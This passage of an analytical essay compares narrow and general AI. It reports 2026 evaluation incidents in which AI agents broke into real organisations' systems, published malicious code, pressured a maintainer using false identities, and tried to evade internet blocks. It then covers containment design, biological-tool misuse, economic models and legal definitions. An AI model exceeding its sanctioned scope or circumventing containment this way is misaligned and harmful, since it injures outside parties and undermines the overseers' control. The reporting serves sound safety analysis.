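After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents involving six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. In those six runs, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

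In each case the model had to find a flag in a fictional setting and could use any method. According to the prompt, the setting was a simulation and the model had no internet access. But Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and the model did have access.

The false statement probably made things worse. A model that finds a real company's website after reading that it can't reach the internet has some reason to treat the website as part of the exercise. Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

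- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and continued the attack each time.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then reasoned that it must be in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

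Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The open connection supports this view, but the behaviour of Opus 4.7 fits it less well. The newest model behaved best, though Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic did not find it until July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything either.

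AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on simulated networks. AISI deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download the tools they needed. In 10 runs (8.2%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious attempt, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases this depended on people being alert.

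Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs, and about one in five of its runs was affected. That rate is a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope. But agents also left the scope in runs where they had everything they needed, so faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

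### Instructions and enforced restrictions

Here are the three cases side by side:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated task | Retrieve a flag by using one named weakness | Find a flag in a fictional setting, by any method | Solve a security challenge on a simulated network |
| Technical limit | Sandboxes with no direct internet access and no intended contact between agents | A block on internet access that the testers wrongly believed was in place | A sandbox around AISI's other systems, with internet access left on |
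| Limit that failed | Both the isolation and the instruction to use only the named weakness | The supposed block; the prompt set no limits on where to look | The sandbox held, but no rule or barrier protected outsiders |
| Remedy announced | Several independent layers of isolation, monitoring of agents' reasoning, and training to stop safely | Stricter checks on test environments and partners, and more monitoring of transcripts | Finer control of internet access, live monitoring, and checks that tasks are solvable |

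An instruction to stay in scope works only if the model follows it, while an enforced restriction works regardless of what the model tries, unless it has a flaw the model can find. OpenAI used both, and both failed. Anthropic's prompt contained neither, since "no internet access" was an incorrect description of the environment, not a rule about what the model could do.

The bracket job rules out network access. If the designer only types this into the prompt, it is an instruction, whereas disconnecting the computer makes it a restriction. But if the simulator has to fetch materials data from a company server, the computer must stay connected to that server, and the restriction depends on how secure the server is. OpenAI's sandboxes had the same weak point, because the service that supplied software had its own network connection.

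Instructions can still make a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in one of its commercial products, and the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. But 1% of 700 agents would still be seven, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others. A low rate per agent therefore offers limited protection when thousands of agents can communicate.

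AISI concludes that good containment should work even if a model tries to get past its boundaries. It also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Permissions, like token budgets, may become unsafe when a newer model replaces an older one.

### What the incidents cannot show

The incidents show that giving a general-purpose model a bounded task doesn't make it a bounded system. They provide no evidence about narrow models, because none were involved.

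The conditions were also unusual. To measure the models' full abilities, all three organisations had switched off safeguards that the public versions normally have. The task was to break into something, so attacking the wrong target was a smaller step than it would be for a system designing a bracket.

Agents have also overstepped outside security tests. On 8 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files the agent could not open. The agent tried and failed to use the shared service to get round the block on internet access.

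The reports also don't show how often bounded tasks go wrong. Anthropic's rate of one run in 23,500 and AISI's 8.2% are not comparable, because Anthropic searched all the runs in which a model could have reached the internet, whereas AISI examined a single set of tests with open access. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it started. Jobs that end without trouble rarely appear in reports, which makes failures look more common than they are, but some failures go unnoticed, as Anthropic's did for months.

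It is also unclear what the models believed was real. AISI's analysis gave mixed results, and AISI could not say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Anthropic and AISI were both arranging for METR to review their cases.

### Harm inside a narrow domain

A narrow model can also do harm without leaving its domain. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that proposes new medicines and normally avoids toxic molecules. To warn about misuse, its makers set it to seek toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons.

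The researchers made none of these molecules, so they did not test the predictions for the new ones. Anyone using such a list would also need materials, equipment and skill that the model does not provide.

None of the limits that failed in the 2026 incidents would have helped here, because the model did not need the internet, and it did exactly what its users asked and then stopped. Removing its ability to recognise toxic molecules would be a poor solution, since it needs that ability to avoid them when it designs medicines. The useful limits are on who can use or alter the model, and on the steps between a design and a finished substance. For example, suppliers can screen customers and orders.

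Recent assessments of biological design tools, which propose or modify molecules such as proteins, find a real risk that varies with what is being designed. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US National Academies report, concluded that existing tools could help design toxins and other fairly simple molecules but not an entirely new virus. Later that year, researchers reported working viruses designed with AI, though these infect only bacteria. People still have to make and test both kinds of design in a laboratory.

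According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have a high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. Once a developer publishes a model in full, anyone can copy it, change its purpose and run it on a private computer, so limits on access no longer work.

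## Economic models and legal definitions of narrow AI

Even if a narrow system works well and stays within its limits, developers may choose a general one because it earns more. Whether narrow systems replace general ones therefore depends partly on this choice, and on whether legislators who wanted to favour narrow systems could distinguish them from general ones in law. An economic model can quantify the choice, but the results depend on its assumptions. A legal definition shows only what officials can administer, which may not match what is safe.

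### An economy of tools and an economy of agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures for 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person and can replicate themselves. Neither is a forecast, and the real economy will probably fall between them.

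In both worlds, output *Y* depends on physical capital *K*, technology *A* and human labour *L*. Agent World adds *N* agents, each of which does as much work as ω people:

Tool World: Y = Kᵅ(AL)¹⁻ᵅ

Agent World: Y = Kᵅ(A(L + ωN))¹⁻ᵅ

Sytsma sets α at 0.35 and lets ω vary between 1 and 10. If an economy with 100 workers adds 1,000 agents that each do the work of two people, its labour rises from 100 to 2,100. With the same capital and technology, it produces about seven times as much.

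The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought. The model represents self-replication by letting the number of agents grow faster than the hardware from some year between 2026 and 2030. Agents also do research, which improves technology. In Tool World, AI can only make each human researcher more productive, by 10% to 90%.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities:

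| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045, relative to an economy without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World ends up producing about 3.6 times as much as Tool World, but a few runs with explosive growth pull this average up. The median difference in growth is 2.6 percentage points a year, which over 20 years would make Agent World only about 1.7 times as large. In 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

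### What produces the difference

The most important assumption is that an agent can completely replace any worker, and no simulation varies it. The human population limits growth in Tool World, and agents remove that limit. Sytsma notes that current AI seems to complement people more than it replaces them, and that Agent World would probably grow much more slowly if this continued. For example, if an engineer still had to approve every aircraft design, adding more agents would not speed up the approval.

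The most important quantity that varies is the amount of computing needed to run one agent, which ranges from 100 to 100,000 petaFLOP-days across the simulations. One petaFLOP-day is the work a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion calculations a second. Sytsma calls the range extremely speculative. It is also hard to reconcile with the accompanying estimate of the brain's computing power, which comes to about a quarter of a petaFLOP-day for a day's work.

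Tool World may underestimate the gains from AI tools, because its tools raise output only by helping researchers. A program that let an engineer design three brackets in the time she now needs for one would not directly raise output in this model. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools make people 14% to 60% more productive across a range of jobs, but applies them only to research. If a third of all workers became 14% more productive, the production formula would give about 3% more output, as much as Tool World gains from AI by 2045.

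The model assumes that people who lose their jobs to agents move smoothly into other work or enjoy the leisure, and that the agents reliably do what people want. It is therefore of little use for assessing problems of labour or control. Sytsma acknowledges that, in practice, displacement could cause unemployment and unrest, and that inequality could worsen if a few companies owned the agents.

The study therefore estimates what an economy would lose by forgoing agents, but not the danger it would avoid. Sytsma calculates that the safety and other unmodelled benefits of Tool World would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's output, depending on how much society dislikes risk, to make up for the lost growth through 2045. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar, given that the danger might include human extinction. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the bar would rise to between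 2.4 and 7.7 times a year's output.

In the simulations, economies in which agents made up less than a quarter of researchers grew only slightly faster than Tool World, and the largest gains came when agents made up at least 90%. This suggests that a cautious government might not get most of the gains from a modest number of agents. But the simulations don't show what a government would gain by raising the share, because the share is a result of each run, and runs that reached 90% generally had cheap and productive agents.

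Sytsma describes Tool World as a world of narrow, specialised systems, but the equations include no measure of how broad a system is. A general-purpose model that only gives advice would also fit Tool World. The study is therefore evidence of a strong incentive to build agents, as Gwern expects, but much weaker evidence about whether those agents or tools would be narrow.

### When a specialised model is cheaper

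A company chooses a system for a particular job, not for the whole economy. Suppose that a specialised model costs *F* to build and *s* each time it does the job, while a general model costs *g* each time. Over *n* jobs, the specialised model is cheaper when

*n* > *F* / (*g* − *s*)

To use invented prices, a specialised bracket model might cost a company £60,000 to build and 10p per bracket to run, while a general model costs £2.10 per bracket. The specialised model would then pay for itself after 30,000 brackets. If the general model's price fell to 50p, breaking even would take 150,000 brackets. Falling prices can therefore make a specialised model a bad investment after the company has paid for it.

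Variety in a company's work also favours general models. A company with 20 kinds of design job, each of which comes up 1,000 times, would spend £1.2 million building specialised models. The general model would do all 20,000 jobs for £42,000. Its developer can charge this little because it spreads training costs over many customers. A developer that spends £1 billion on training and is paid for 100 billion jobs needs to recover only 1p per job.

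The formula leaves out quality. If the cheap model makes more mistakes, the company also has to pay an engineer to find them, and her time may cost far more than the computing.

NVIDIA's small contest-trained programming model and Fort's scanner suggest that smaller models could bring large savings. But NVIDIA sells processors for training and running models, and Fort also has a commercial interest. Neither result comes from a controlled comparison of the cost per finished job.

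The small models in both cases were also general-purpose, or had started that way. Small models are cheap to run because they do less computing for each token, whether or not they are narrow. A company that wants to save money may therefore choose a small general-purpose model and never build a narrow one, unless it has a legal reason to.

### The European definition

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts special duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. It defines these as models that show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. This is close to the ordinary meaning of "general-purpose", but a company can't easily check whether its own model qualifies.

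The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler indicator. The Commission decided that it could not list every ability that makes a model general. Instead, it normally counts a model as general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a computer performs).
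- It can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

Developers can easily check the first condition by estimating training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained to test data filtering had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, so they took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and fall below the threshold. They would have exceeded the threshold in the Commission's draft, which was 10²² according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it because the examples between the two values were research models from universities and non-profit groups.

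The second condition exists because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission considers that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

The indicator has exceptions in both directions. A model that meets both conditions is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one that fails a condition still counts if it is in fact broad. The Commission's examples show how this works:

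| Model | Training, in FLOP | Meets the output condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably general-purpose |
| Transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | Not general-purpose if it can do only this |
| Generates music with lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | Not general-purpose if it can do only this |
| Plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | Not general-purpose |
| Generates text but can't do many tasks | 10²² | Yes | Not general-purpose |

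The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### A weather model and a bracket adviser

The Commission also lists the example of a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. The model produces maps of temperature and wind rather than language, so it fails the second condition, and its narrow range of tasks confirms that it is not general-purpose. This result is sensible, whereas a rule based on computing alone would have put the model in the same class as a chatbot.

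The case is harder if the developer adds written forecasts for farmers. The model now generates text and meets both conditions, so whether it counts as general-purpose depends on whether it can do anything else. The Commission sets no test for this, though it says it may use benchmarks in future. If the developer added the text feature by attaching a large language model, the combined system contains a general-purpose model, even if it only writes forecasts.

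If a company fine-tunes a large language model to advise only bracket designers, the original is still a general-purpose model, and its developer keeps its legal duties. The bracket company takes on duties of its own only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the company fine-tunes it on a billion, the fine-tuning uses about 1/15,000 of the original computing.

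The Commission still treats a general-purpose model as general-purpose when a company sells it for only one trade. This is also right for safety, because fine-tuning usually leaves the model's other abilities in place. A developer that had removed those abilities, using one of the methods tested in the laboratory, would need a way to prove it.

Misclassifying a model under this definition has fairly minor consequences. The basic duties are to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, apply to the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer whose model is wrongly classed as general-purpose has to do some paperwork. If the law banned general systems, a misclassification could end a useful project or let a dangerous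 one continue.

### Aguirre's combination of three traits

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a ban of this kind. The ban would cover systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, the three traits that Casper and colleagues also use. Developers could still build systems with one or two of these traits. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

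He sorts the permitted systems in a chapter on the essay's website, Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*:

| High in | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | A program that bids in auctions | Among the least problematic |
| Generality only | A small language model | Among the least problematic |
| Intelligence only | AlphaGo | Among the least problematic |
| Generality and intelligence | A system that only answers questions | Permitted, but needs major efforts to manage |
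| All three | Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | Prohibited |

To enforce this, Aguirre suggests four measures:

1. Developers would measure and report the computing they use to train and run models.
2. Governments would cap both amounts by law and through security features built into AI chips.
3. Developers of systems with all three traits would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they were not careless. More limited systems would have a safe harbour from this rule.
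4. Regulators would demand more evidence of safety for riskier systems.

The liability rule could change which system a company buys. If liability added £1 to the general system's original price of £2.10 per bracket, the specialised system would pay for itself after 20,000 brackets instead of 30,000. This assumes the general system has all three traits. If the general system only answers questions, the rule gives the company no reason to switch.

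Aguirre claims that people could get almost everything they want from AI without the prohibited combination, although cures for diseases would take longer. Sytsma's figures suggest a much larger loss, but they come from a Tool World in which AI does little beyond helping researchers. Neither has tested how much of autonomous agents' work people could do with better tools.

The proposal also allows composite systems that are both highly general and highly capable, as long as no component comes close to artificial general intelligence and people keep strict control of the whole. Recombination is a danger in such systems, so Aguirre would require guarantees that limit what they can do. Each would consist of a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, ideally a mathematical proof. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but he describes extending this to AI as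 very ambitious.

### Narrow AI in a treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for MIRI, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A separate draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

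The MIRI draft sorts new training runs by the computing they use:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², it is unrestricted.

The treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility. It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, because better methods can make up for less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, so it would not require approval.

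The coalition would exempt narrow AI from the research restrictions, allowing work on safe systems for particular applications, such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

The main text of the proposal contains no such exemption from the computing limit. A weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the European Commission would exclude as narrow, would apparently be illegal under the proposal. The models of O'Brien and colleagues, which fall below the European threshold, would need approval and monitoring.

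The two sets of rules differ because they guard against different mistakes. The Commission can classify a model by what it does, since an error mostly affects paperwork. Scher and colleagues expect governments to distrust one another and to hide projects if they can. Inspectors can count chips and check how people use them, but a government could easily claim that a secret general model was only for weather forecasting.

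Existing models would stay in use under the treaty. GPT-OSS-120b, the most reliable of the small models in Fort's tests, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a company could not train another model at that scale, but it could keep running this one. The treaty might leave people with many old general-purpose models and new narrow ones.

### When a narrow system grows after approval

The main objection to all these rules is that a system can become broader or more autonomous after approval. For example, a regulator might approve the flood planner as an adviser, and a year later the city might connect it to the sluice gates and let it read contractors' emails and place orders. The system would then have far more autonomy, but it would not have crossed any computing threshold, because nobody had trained anything. The city would also have a good reason for each change, because each new permission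 saves more staff time.

In experiments by Roland and colleagues, retraining on about half a million tokens mostly reversed unlearning. Such retraining takes far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model, which is the European threshold, so a company could restore a removed skill without becoming the provider of a new model.

One reply is to make approval depend on the facts staying the same, as the Commission already does for some of the largest models. A developer can argue that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP does not belong in the highest-risk class. If the Commission agrees, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially. A regulator could likewise approve the flood planner only with a particular model, set of tools and permissions. The city would then have to apply again before connecting the gates, though someone would still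 have to notice if it failed to do so.

Aguirre would use liability to make unsafe expansion expensive. He would also limit the computing power used to run systems as well as to train them, so that an owner could not give an approved system vastly more computing. He warns that once a developer releases a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove its built-in safeguards, so he would restrict which powerful models developers may publish.

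Scher and colleagues rely less on narrow systems staying narrow, because the limits they propose apply to every new training run. But they focus on training and say that controls on running existing models would have to be more invasive. Their plan works only if existing models are not too dangerous when given more tools and freedom. They wrote in November 2025, and the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 has made that assumption harder to defend.
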